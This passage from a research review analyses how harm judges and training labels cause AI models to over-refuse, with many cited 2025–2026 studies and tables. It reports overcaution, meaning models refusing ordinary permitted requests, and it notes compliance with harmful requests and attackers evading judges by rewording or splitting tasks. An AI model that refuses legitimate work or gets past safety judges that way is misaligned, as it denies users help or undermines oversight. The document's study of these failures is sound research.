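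| Reward on harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, two runs | Qwen2.5-7B, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7% | 17.9% |
| Jev's probability | 25.6%, 15.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 9.0%, 24.0% | not run |
| Jev's probability, gpt-4o-mini for uncertain cases | 49.7%, 39.3% | 74.3%, 17.7% |
| gpt-4o-mini for every case | 29.7%, 31.5% | 19.2%, 15.5% |
| Jev's probability, plus helpfulness on the other prompts | 42.8%, 22.9% | 70.2%, 26.6% |
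| WildGuard's probability | 59.1%, 19.6% | not run |

False positives in uncertain cases may have increased over-refusal, but the results are mixed. In the mixed design, gpt-4o-mini replaced Jev as the judge whenever Jev was less than 93% confident. A human audit found that gpt-4o-mini flagged 58.1% of the harmless responses in that band. On Llama, this design produced clearly more over-refusal in both runs than Jev alone. But when gpt-4o-mini judged every response, including the uncertain ones, over-refusal stayed close to its starting level. On Qwen, the mixed design raised over-refusal in only one of two runs. The audit percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 31 harmless responses, so the false positive rate itself is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found that gpt-5.6-sol flagged 25.8% of the same responses, but they didn't train a model with it.

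Chance had a large effect throughout. Two runs with WildGuard as the judge, identical except for the random seed, ended at 59.1% and 19.6%. A developer who trained once with each of two judges could easily pick the worse one. The choice of test also mattered. On the safe half of XSTest, every trained Llama model refused between 2.8% and 9.6% of the prompts, and the differences between judges nearly disappeared.

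Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, changed only the preference labels used to train Gemma-4-12B. They trained it with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled 443 pairs in two ways. In the first, it answered narrow questions, such as whether the request asked for step-by-step instructions, and fixed rules turned the answers into a preference. In the second, it judged each response directly. The two methods gave different labels to 93 pairs (21%).

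Over five runs with each set of labels, the models refused an average of 40.5% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts with the rules and 45.6% with the direct judgments, while refusals of toxic prompts hardly changed. Five runs on similar data in their main experiment differed by less than one percentage point, so chance probably doesn't explain the five-point gap. Changing a fifth of the labels can evidently change how often a model over-refuses without making it safer.

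Nobody checked which of the 93 labels were right, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of wrong labels. The rules also had false positives. On 182 prompts with human answers, the language model flagged a request for step-by-step instructions in 43 where people found none, and it missed none that people found. On a sensitive topic, such a false positive makes the rules treat a refusal as justified. The selection of pairs may also have favoured the rules, since all 443 came from a set that the rules could rank.

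When a judge fails to recognize harm, the policy trained on its judgments can also learn that error. *CleanRM* (2026) describes policies that complied with harmful requests after training against reward models that had learned from noisy feedback. One policy wrote messages to persuade a teenager to try drugs. A policy trained against a corrected reward model refused the same requests. The paper gives selected examples without rates, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

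### A classifier that decides directly

In all the runs above, the judge influenced the model through a reward. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) instead built a classifier into Llama-3.2-1B itself. The classifier's label for a request determines whether the model answers ("safe") or refuses ("unsafe").

They trained the classifier on 18,000 ordinary instructions and 18,000 prompts that had drawn at least one unsafe response from some model. On held-out prompts from the same sources, it separated the two groups almost perfectly. On XSTest, the complete model refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only about 32% of the safe ones. The safe prompts it refused included the question about killing a Python process.

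When the researchers set the switch to "safe" by hand, the model answered 95.2% of the safe prompts, about as many as the original Llama model. Nearly all the over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, which must have flagged about two thirds of the safe prompts. Its training data probably explains this, because ordinary instructions seldom contain words like "kill", so a classifier can do very well on such data by reacting to those words.

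In this design, every false positive from the classifier becomes a refusal. Other verdicts can't outweigh it, as they sometimes can in training. But the error stays in one place, and changing the switch undoes it.

### How the results compare with the calculation

The log-odds calculation correctly predicts the direction of change when the reward is clear. If refusing gets a higher average reward than answering, refusals should become more common, and they did under the Qwen team's safety-only reward. Mu and colleagues tested the medium-sized OpenAI models before and after reinforcement learning. The model trained with human ratings over-refused 11.3% of the time after fine-tuning and 24.7% after reinforcement learning. For the model trained with rules, the rate fell from 10.0% to 6.3%. The two models were nearly equal after fine-tuning, so the later difference came from the reward used in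 reinforcement learning.

The size of the effect is much harder to check, because the calculation gives a range wide enough to fit most results. With a false positive rate of about 9% in the labels on requests, the model could over-refuse almost never, if the errors are spread evenly among requests that it treats alike, or 9% of the time or somewhat more, if they are concentrated. On the internal test, OpenAI's largest model with rules over-refused 5.1% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the model trained only for helpfulness. Both figures fall within the range.

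Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten should have had much the same effect as dividing β by ten for that part of the reward. The calculation would predict a drastic change for any request near the dividing line, but over-refusal rose only from 9.7% to 12.3%. Either training stopped well short of the optimum or most requests were already far from the line, and the published averages don't show which.

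One result goes against the simple version of the calculation, in which a model that starts with fewer refusals ends with fewer. Without fine-tuning on ideal responses, the OpenAI model's over-refusal rate started at 2.7% and ended at 11.2%. With fine-tuning, it started at 10.0% and ended at 6.3%. The ideal responses included good answers to harmless requests, so fine-tuning probably taught the model to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, even though it raised the average refusal rate. The calculation depends on the starting refusal rate for each group of requests rather than the average.

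Lee and colleagues' results with a 0-or-1 reward also don't fit the calculation well, since it predicts that turning a judge's probabilities into verdicts exaggerates whichever way the judge leans. On Llama, models trained on verdicts over-refused no more on average than models trained on probabilities, and they stayed more vulnerable to harmful requests. Most groups of responses to harmful prompts gave no training signal under the 0-or-1 reward, so it had few chances to exaggerate the judge's leaning.

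None of these studies changed only the false positive rate on harmless requests. A larger grader also makes fewer false negatives, a different judge has a different policy and calibration, and a different set of labels may be better or worse in ways nobody checked. The studies also don't report flag rates for groups of similar requests, which the calculation requires.

The missing experiment would start from requests with trusted labels and flip a tenth of the harmless ones to "harmful". The errors would fall on different requests at each pass in one set of runs, on the same scattered requests in a second, and all on one topic in a third. The model, prompts and β would stay fixed. For a model that learns each training request separately, the calculation predicts almost no over-refusal on those requests in the first set and about 10% in the other two, concentrated on the chosen topic in the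 third. Each set would need many more than two runs, because Lee and colleagues' paired runs ended far apart.

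## Ambiguous and dual-use requests

An experiment that deliberately flips labels needs requests whose correct label is undisputed, and many requests don't have one. The wording may be unclear, the user's purpose may be unknown, or people may disagree about what a model should help with. More careful labelling resolves most doubts about wording, but it can't reveal a user's purpose or settle a disagreement over policy.

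### Wording, purpose and policy

"How do I kill a python?" could be about a snake or a computer program. A labeller or judge that can see the rest of the conversation will usually know which. Loose labelling instructions cause similar doubts. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), cybersecurity experts rating requests disagreed about whether extracting data from a Windows credentials file required the skill of an "apprentice" or a "practitioner". Sharper definitions and several raters per request would remove many such disagreements.

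A user's purpose is harder to judge because the text often doesn't contain it. Suppose 1,000 people ask how a certain piece of malware survives a reboot, all in the same words, and 10 of them plan to attack someone. A request judge gives all 1,000 the same verdict. If it calls the requests harmless, it misses all 10 attackers, and if it calls them harmful, it produces 990 false positives. Either way, it flags attackers at the same rate as everyone else, so its Youden's index (J) is 0, and better labels can't raise it.

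Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, measured how much helpful information honest users miss because of this uncertainty. They took 398 requests that look harmful, gave each a benign purpose, and listed about 18 pieces of harmless information that would serve each purpose. Fourteen models supplied 10.5% to 37.6% of that information when they saw only the request, and 25.1% to 72.1% when the request included the purpose. When a simulated user explained the purpose during a longer conversation, the range was 37.0% to 75.2%.

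Some of that last gain comes from having more turns, since a piece of information counted if it appeared in any of them. But when users only pushed back, rephrased the question or made small talk, the models supplied 15.3% to 49.6% of the information, so the explanation itself mattered. The highest harm score in a conversation also rose more when users explained their purpose, by 0.6 to 2.4 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.2 to 1.8 points when they didn't. Every purpose in the study was genuine, but an attacker could type the same explanation.

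People still disagree over policy even when they all understand the request. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for requests in the middle and upper part of the range, such as a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Traits like these explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% including combinations of traits. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between the requests, so the study shows that some disagreement is systematic but not how much.

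### What an overconfident score costs

A judge can express doubt about a request by giving it a probability of harm near 0.5. Many judges are overconfident, however, and this affects how often the trained model refuses. Suppose the true probability of harm is 0.5 for a group of requests, for example because half of the people who send them mean harm. When the reward uses the judge's score directly, training shifts the log-odds of refusal by (2 × score − 1)/β. The table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the model initially refuses 5% of the time.

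| Judge's average score | Shift in log-odds | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8 | 0.002% |
| 0.4 | −2 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.6 | +2 | 28% |
| 0.9 | +8 | 99% |

Training leaves the refusal rate unchanged at a score of 0.5. At a score of 0.9, the model refuses almost every time, although half of these users deserve an answer. If the developer keeps all scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the refusal rate can't exceed 28%.

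*Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced an early method for training on a language model's judgments of harm. The judge compared two responses and gave the probability that each was the less harmful one, and Anthropic trained a preference model on those probabilities. When the judge answered directly, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated and worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. When it reasoned step by step first, it usually stated in its reasoning which response was better, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Models trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses, so Anthropic limited how close the probabilities could get to 0 or 1.

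The researchers responded by clamping the probabilities, which means moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so they used 40–60% for their main results. They judged the improvement by reading responses and did not measure over-refusal. The 28% limit also doesn't apply to their set-up, because a preference model exaggerates preferences much more, turning a 60% preference for refusing into a 75% refusal rate at the same β.

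Clamping the judge's scores to 0.4–0.6 weakens correct judgments as much as mistaken ones. If the judge scores a request for a methamphetamine recipe at 0.99, clamping lowers the score to 0.6, and a model that starts out refusing 5% of such requests will refuse at most 28% after training. When nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, clamping has the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.5. A developer who then lowers β to restore refusals of dangerous requests also brings back the damage from overconfident scores.

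A better solution, though it takes more compute, is to run the judge's reasoning several times and use the share of runs that end in "harmful" as the score. Ambiguous requests should then get middling scores, while clear ones stay near 0 or 1. This works only if the verdict on ambiguous requests varies between runs, because a judge that flags one ten times out of ten is still overconfident.

Even with a perfectly calibrated judge, training doesn't change how often the model refuses requests that are equally likely to be harmful or harmless. A model that starts out refusing 60% of these requests will still refuse 60% after training.

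### Rewarding a safe answer

The model described so far can only answer in full or refuse. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues describe, adds a partial answer. During fine-tuning, the model learns to answer harmless requests in full, to answer restricted ones at a high level without operational detail, and to refuse the rest while offering alternatives. During reinforcement learning, its reward is helpfulness times safety, each scored from 0 to 1. More severe violations get lower safety scores. The model can earn a high helpfulness score by doing the task, but also by offering useful alternatives or explaining a refusal well.

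This reward tolerates many false positives. Suppose that a full answer to a harmless question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and a refusal scores 0.3. If the judge wrongly gives a safety score of 0 to a share f of the safe answers, the average rewards are:

answering: 0.9 × (1 − f)

refusing: 0.3

Refusing scores higher on average than answering only when f, the share of safe answers the judge flags, is above two thirds. With the fixed 5-point penalty in the earlier example, the threshold was 12%. The log-odds of refusal shift by (0.9f − 0.6)/β. At β = 0.1, a model that refuses 5% of the time before training refuses 1.2% of the time afterward if the judge flags half of the safe answers, and 15% if it flags 80%.

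Using the product leaves less room for false negatives than the fixed penalty does. If the judge misses a share m of harmful answers, they earn 0.9m on average, which is more than a refusal earns once m exceeds one third. With the fixed penalty, harmful answers earn more than a refusal only if the judge misses over 88% of them. A developer who uses the product therefore needs a judge that rarely misses harmful answers.

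Suppose a partial answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and always passes as safe. It then always beats a refusal, and it beats a full answer whenever the full answer's average safety score is below two thirds. When full answers score below that, the model learns to give partial answers instead of refusing. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people rated 3,840 responses and preferred partial compliance whatever the user's motive, while the reward models tended to reinforce refusals. Developers should therefore check that the helpfulness score ranks partial answers above refusals. Partial answers can also hide over-refusal. A licensed pyrotechnician who needs the firing current gets little from general safety advice, and a test that counts only refusals won't detect the problem.

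Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many other ways. A language model classified the intent of each prompt, graded the safety of each response, and graded the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. The table compares the results of safe-completion training with those of training to refuse.

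| Intent of the prompt | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | GPT-5 compared with o3: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of GPT-5's responses safe, against 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and less helpful in 32%. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared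 with 42.7% of o3's.

Better-written refusals could account for most of the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. Part of the gain may also come from helping people whom the older model should not have refused, since the intent classifier errs toward labeling prompts malicious. For ambiguous requests, the most important result is that safety improved on dual-use prompts in the controlled pair without any loss of helpfulness.

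### Should a judge look at the purpose or the answer?

The argument for judging intent is that the same answer can be fine for one person and dangerous for another. OpenAI's policy still considers intent. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. A judge that looks only at the answer has to set the same limit for everyone, so professionals lose detail that would be safe to give them.

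Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that models should consider intent. They tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts that students had written while defending networks in a US competition. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote the first group without those statements, refusals fell to 13.7%, so stating a legitimate purpose made refusal more likely. They suggest that models associate such statements with jailbreaks, in which attackers often claim to be security researchers.

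The argument for judging the answer also starts from the fact that anyone can claim a good purpose or conceal a bad one. Linder and colleagues describe a request to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download the files and delete the logs. Three leading models refused it with one preamble and complied with another, although the requested actions were identical. If a judge relies on stated intent, an attacker can turn a correct refusal into a false negative by leaving out the incriminating sentence.

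Linder and colleagues would have the judge consider five factors and ignore the user's stated intent: how much of an attack the response would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise it requires, how much the response would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. The last factor still takes purpose into account, but as an average over users. Experts found this factor very hard to rate consistently, and Linder and colleagues think it should be based on usage data.

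Judging answers can also go wrong. An attacker can split a job into small requests whose answers each look harmless, as happened in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. People also disagree about which answers are harmful. In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, raters disagreed in 143 of 525 cases, and their average Cohen's kappa was only 0.31. A fifth rater called 57 of the disputed responses harmful and 86 safe.

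For a training reward, judging the answer seems a better default than judging the user's intent, because the judge can see the answer. Intent becomes useful when there is more evidence for it than the user's word. Linder and colleagues suggest wider access for verified professionals. So do Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) in *BioTIER*, a benchmark of 542 biology prompts, 149 of which they consider unsuitable for the general public but suitable for verified researchers. To learn this distinction, a model would need to see the user's verified status during training, and the reward would have to depend on it. Otherwise the model would learn the same refusal rate for both groups.

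### Changing the intent and keeping the task

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adjust their help when only the apparent intent changes. The benchmark has 115 sets of prompts, each with benign, dual-use and malicious versions of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them and graded the responses of 20 models.

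GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety scores, but GPT-5.4 more often responded safely to all three versions of a task. Across five slightly different wordings of a dual-use prompt, models gave only safe responses 53% of the time, only unsafe ones 21%, and a mixture 25%. A developer who tests only one wording could easily misjudge how a model handles the request.

The researchers also sorted the responses to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. Outright refusals were too rare to analyse.

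| Response to a dual-use prompt | Share of responses | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the question | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original question | 22% | 52% |

High-level answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones. An answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal which weakness to attack. A harm judge that treats vagueness as a sign of safety would therefore produce false negatives, and safe-completion training would reward the model for giving vague but unsafe answers. Changing the task worked much better than answering at a high level, for example by turning a question about getting past a bank's fraud checks into one about recognising fraud.

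Models may give high-level answers mainly to the riskiest prompts, so the table doesn't prove that changing the task makes a response safer. The percentages may also be too low, because when people checked a sample of the grades, the grader's harm scores for dual-use prompts were on average 0.71 points below theirs on a scale from 0 to 3. The prompts are synthetic, and real users may phrase their requests differently.

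Uppaal and colleagues then took the dual-use prompts that had led to unsafe responses and asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models usually chose an unrestricted answer, which means they hadn't recognised the risk. Others, including GPT-5.4, more often recognised that the answer needed limits but had given unsafe details anyway. Better labels on requests could help models recognise the risk, but models that already recognise it and still give unsafe details probably need a reward based on their responses.

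### Refusals in biology and security work

Refusals were rare in *OpenSafeIntent* but are common in some professional fields. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks in three versions. The benign version involved a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. The table shows refusal rates for six of the models in May 2026.

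| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign tasks as Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use task, so the extra caution brought no benefit on those tasks. Weidener and colleagues counted refusals of dual-use tasks as correct and refusals of benign tasks as mistakes, and calculated a Youden's index of 0.67 for Opus 4.5 and 0.23 for Opus 4.7. Grok 4.20 had the highest index, 0.79, and a much lower overall refusal rate.

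Whether a refusal of a dual-use task is correct depends on the policy. One of the dual-use tasks in *RefusalBench* is to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes a very similar task, designing peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, but classes it as routine because researchers do such work to develop antivenoms. A model that refuses both tasks gets credit in *RefusalBench* but counts as refusing legitimate research in *BioSecBench-Refusal*.

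Wintermute and colleagues tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard, such as a request to produce a harmless-looking protein that turns out to be a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The two rates were strongly correlated (0.91), which suggests that the systems reacted more to alarming words than to the hazard itself.

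Most of these refusals came from filters, so they are weak evidence about the effects of training. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. When the researchers asked agents to assess the tasks instead of carrying them out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous ones, compared with 13% before. This small improvement is uncertain because filters blocked so many of the runs.

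Over-refusal was much less common in *BioTIER*, which uses biology questions rather than design tasks. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of its 144 benign prompts. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Opus 4.7 78.7%, and most of their refusals involved topics close to dangerous ones, such as virology. These results suggest that a test of ordinary biology questions would miss most over-refusal.

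Protection can improve without increasing over-refusal. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on *BioTIER*'s high-risk prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answer rate on benign prompts changed by at most about two percentage points. Nearly all its refusals now came from a filter, so the improvement probably didn't come from retraining. Under-refusal is also a problem in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), safeguards did little to stop novices from getting help with dual-use tasks, and access to language models often raised their performance to expert level.

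The models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused 12.2% of students' prompts about security work. They refused 43.8% of those about securing systems against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs. These figures include vague answers as well as outright refusals. The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Newer models may behave differently.

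Vocabulary explained only part of the pattern. Campbell and colleagues trained one classifier to predict refusals from alarming words and statements of authorisation, and another to predict them from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.57 and the second 0.83. Refusals also clustered by meaning. Among the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, the models refused 32.7% on average, compared with 12.3% among the ten closest to an answered prompt.

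## How wrong labels spread to similar requests

The security students' prompts that were refused clustered by meaning, which suggests that models extend what they learn to similar requests. A harm judge scores only the prompts in the training set, but the trained model also refuses requests that no judge has scored. Training adjusts weights that the model uses for many requests, so learning to refuse one prompt makes the model more likely to refuse others with the same word, topic or framing.

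Suppose that, in a toy model, two features can raise the log-odds of refusal, the word "kill" and an intention to hurt someone. The model initially refuses 5% of requests of every kind. The training set contains many requests like "How do I kill my neighbour?", and the judge correctly flags them all. The two features always occur together in this data, so training strengthens both equally. If training raises the log-odds of refusal on these requests by 8, the model refuses 99% of them, and each feature contributes 4. The Python question contains the word without the intention, so its log-odds rise by 4 and its refusal rate goes from 5% to 74%.

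A wrong label spreads refusal to more harmless requests. If the judge flags the Python question itself, training also strengthens a third feature, that the request is about programming. The model then becomes more likely to refuse a question about sorting a list, which has nothing in common with murder. Real models use far more features, and correct verdicts on other programming questions would counteract this effect.

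### Harmless parts of harmful requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the harmless parts of a harmful training request "refusal triggers". For example, a request for a fake testimonial video is harmful because the video would deceive customers, but the request also contains the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". A model that learns to refuse the whole request may also start refusing harmless requests that contain those phrases.

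The researchers had GPT-4o extract the triggers by listing the harmless events in each harmful request and rewriting the request around them. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve them "legally and securely". If GPT-4o refused the rewritten request, they repeated the extraction. GPT-4o also wrote three variants of each trigger, each less similar to the trigger than the one before.

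The table shows how often a Llama 3 model refused these harmless requests. The model was an "uncensored" version that rarely refused anything at the start. In the last column, refusals had a fifth of the weight in fine-tuning and answers to harmless requests had the rest.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71% |
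| Same content, reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 71% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64% |
| Any elements dropped | 2.0% | 96% | 45% |

The model trained only on refusals refused almost everything, so the last column is more informative. In that column, refusals became less common as requests got further from the training data, but even the most distant variants were refused 45% of the time.

Xue and colleagues also compared requests by the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on refusals and gave it ordinary chat requests from the Koala test set. On average, the activations for requests it refused were closer to those for the nearest triggers than the activations for requests it answered were. Because this is a difference between group averages, a developer can't tell from it how reliably closeness predicts whether the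 model will refuse a particular request.

If triggers cause the spread, harmless examples that contain triggers should limit it better than unrelated examples. To test this, the researchers trained the Llama 3 model with either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 harmless requests built from the triggers.

| Training | Koala requests refused | School mathematics refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) |
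|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning, general instructions | 57% | 96% | 99.9% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning, matched requests | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, general instructions | 7% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, matched requests | 4% | 0% | 57% | 25% |

The 248 matched requests limited over-refusal far better than about 90 times as many general ones. After fine-tuning, the model refused 21% of Koala requests when the researchers built the harmless examples from the triggers, but 60% when they used the most distant variants instead. However, the matched data also led models to answer more harmful requests, especially in reinforcement learning, where the share answered tripled. The paper overstates the benefit when it describes refusals as falling below their starting level, because after fine-tuning this model still refused more on every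 harmless test than it had before training. All these figures come from a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals worded differently.

### What the stock apology adds

The wording of the refusals also affects how far they spread. *Refuse without Refusal* divides a typical safety response into a statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, keeping the statement, the rationale or both in the safety responses. The next table shows how often the models refused harmless requests, from the harmless half of XSTest and a similar set, OKTest, and how often they answered harmful ones, from MaliciousInstruct. Half-hearted answers to harmless requests count as refusals.

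| Model | Over-refusal: statement only | Over-refusal: rationale only | Over-refusal: both | Harmful answered: statement only | Harmful answered: rationale only | Harmful answered: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 35% | 60% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 45% | 24% | 48% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 32% | 52% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 29% | 53% | 0% | 3% | 2% |

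Training on rationales alone cut over-refusal by 14 to 29 percentage points compared with training on the statement alone. It may have made the models slightly less safe, but when GPT-5.1 graded the responses, the rationale-only models answered at most 2% of the harmful requests. Every model answered 5% or less of the requests in AdvBench, a second harmful set. The pattern also held for models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The length of the rationales doesn't explain the drop in over-refusal, because one-sentence rationales, about as long as the statements, worked roughly as well as full ones.

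When the number of safety examples increased from 256 to 2,048, over-refusal in the statement-only Llama model rose from 54% to 82%, while in the rationale-only model it stayed at about 35%.

The apology's repetition seems to matter more than its meaning. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, Llama's over-refusal rose from 35% to 55%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. When asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, the model with this prefix thanked the user and recommended a plumber, while the rationale-only model explained how to use epoxy putty. Replacing the standard apology with 15 differently worded ones reduced Llama's over-refusal from 60% to 45% but made no difference for Gemma.

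*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this spread. The researchers trained a Llama 3 model to respond to harmful requests with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence or a response written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences within about 100 steps and also used them to answer harmful requests outside the training set. When the responses differed, it didn't settle on a single text. A model can learn to answer every request with the same sentence without attending to what each one asks, so a rough cue is enough to trigger that sentence. The experiment covered only harmful requests, so applying the explanation to harmless ones is an inference.

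*Refuse without Refusal* shows that a single word can become a cue for refusal. All 256 training responses contained rationales, but only the 51 or so that answered requests containing a chosen word also began with an apology. When that word was "steal", Mistral's over-refusal on 50 harmless questions containing "steal" rose from 32% to 60%. The effect was often smaller. For example, choosing "kill" raised Llama's over-refusal on harmless "kill" questions from 18% to 24%, a difference of three questions. Llama also refused more questions about money whichever word the researchers chose, so some of the increases were not specific to the chosen word.

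### Why an update on one prompt affects another

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured how strongly training on one prompt affects another. If the model trains on a refusal of prompt x, the change in its probability of refusing another prompt x′ is roughly

change in P(refusal of x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K compares the two prompts' gradients, which describe how a small change in each weight would alter the model's scores for the next word. If changing the same weights affects the scores for both prompts in similar ways, K is large and the refusal carries over from one prompt to the other. Computing K in full is impractical for a large model, so it was approximated for the first word of the response, where a refusal usually begins.

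Researchers fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and refusals of 1,000 harmful prompts. As the models learned to refuse harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts with alarming wording. In the smallest model, K between the harmful prompts and these harmless ones stayed high and nearly constant throughout fine-tuning, so training on refusals did little to separate them. Early in training, the same model's probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt about hurricanes reached roughly 10%.

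Lu and colleagues also found that alarming but harmless prompts were more similar to ordinary prompts, as measured by K, than ordinary prompts were to one another. They did not test wrong labels, but this result suggests that mislabelling the Python question could do more damage to ordinary requests than mislabelling an ordinary question. Harm judges also tend to make more mistakes on alarming wording, so the more damaging errors would also be more likely.

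Contrastive refinement is a short training stage added before the same safety fine-tuning to reduce K. It used 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones from XSTest. The training froze the later layers and moved activations at a middle layer closer together for prompts of the same kind and further apart for prompts of different kinds. The table compares this method with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with adding the XSTest prompts to the fine-tuning data.

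| Model and training | OR-Bench-Hard refused | PHTest refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 66% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest prompts added | 47% | 17% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive stage first | 29% | 9% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 41% | 15% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B, XSTest prompts added | 41% | 15% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B, contrastive stage first | 15% | 10% | 91% |

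PHTest is another set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The improvement supports the explanation, since the later fine-tuning was the same and K between the two kinds of prompt fell substantially. The contrastive stage took under a minute, but it lowered Llama's accuracy from 56% to 51% on a set of difficult science questions and from 45% to 39% on another knowledge test.

The ordinary Llama model refused 41% of the time, while Xue and colleagues found a refusal rate of 99.9% on the same test in a Llama 3 model trained with general instructions. How far refusals spread evidently depends a great deal on the details of training.

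### Recognising a harmless request and still refusing it

A model might refuse the Python question because it wrongly judges the question harmful, or because the wording triggers a refusal even though the model represents the question as harmless. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the second happens. They examined activations at the last word of the user's request and at the end of the prompt, after the formatting markers that follow the request.

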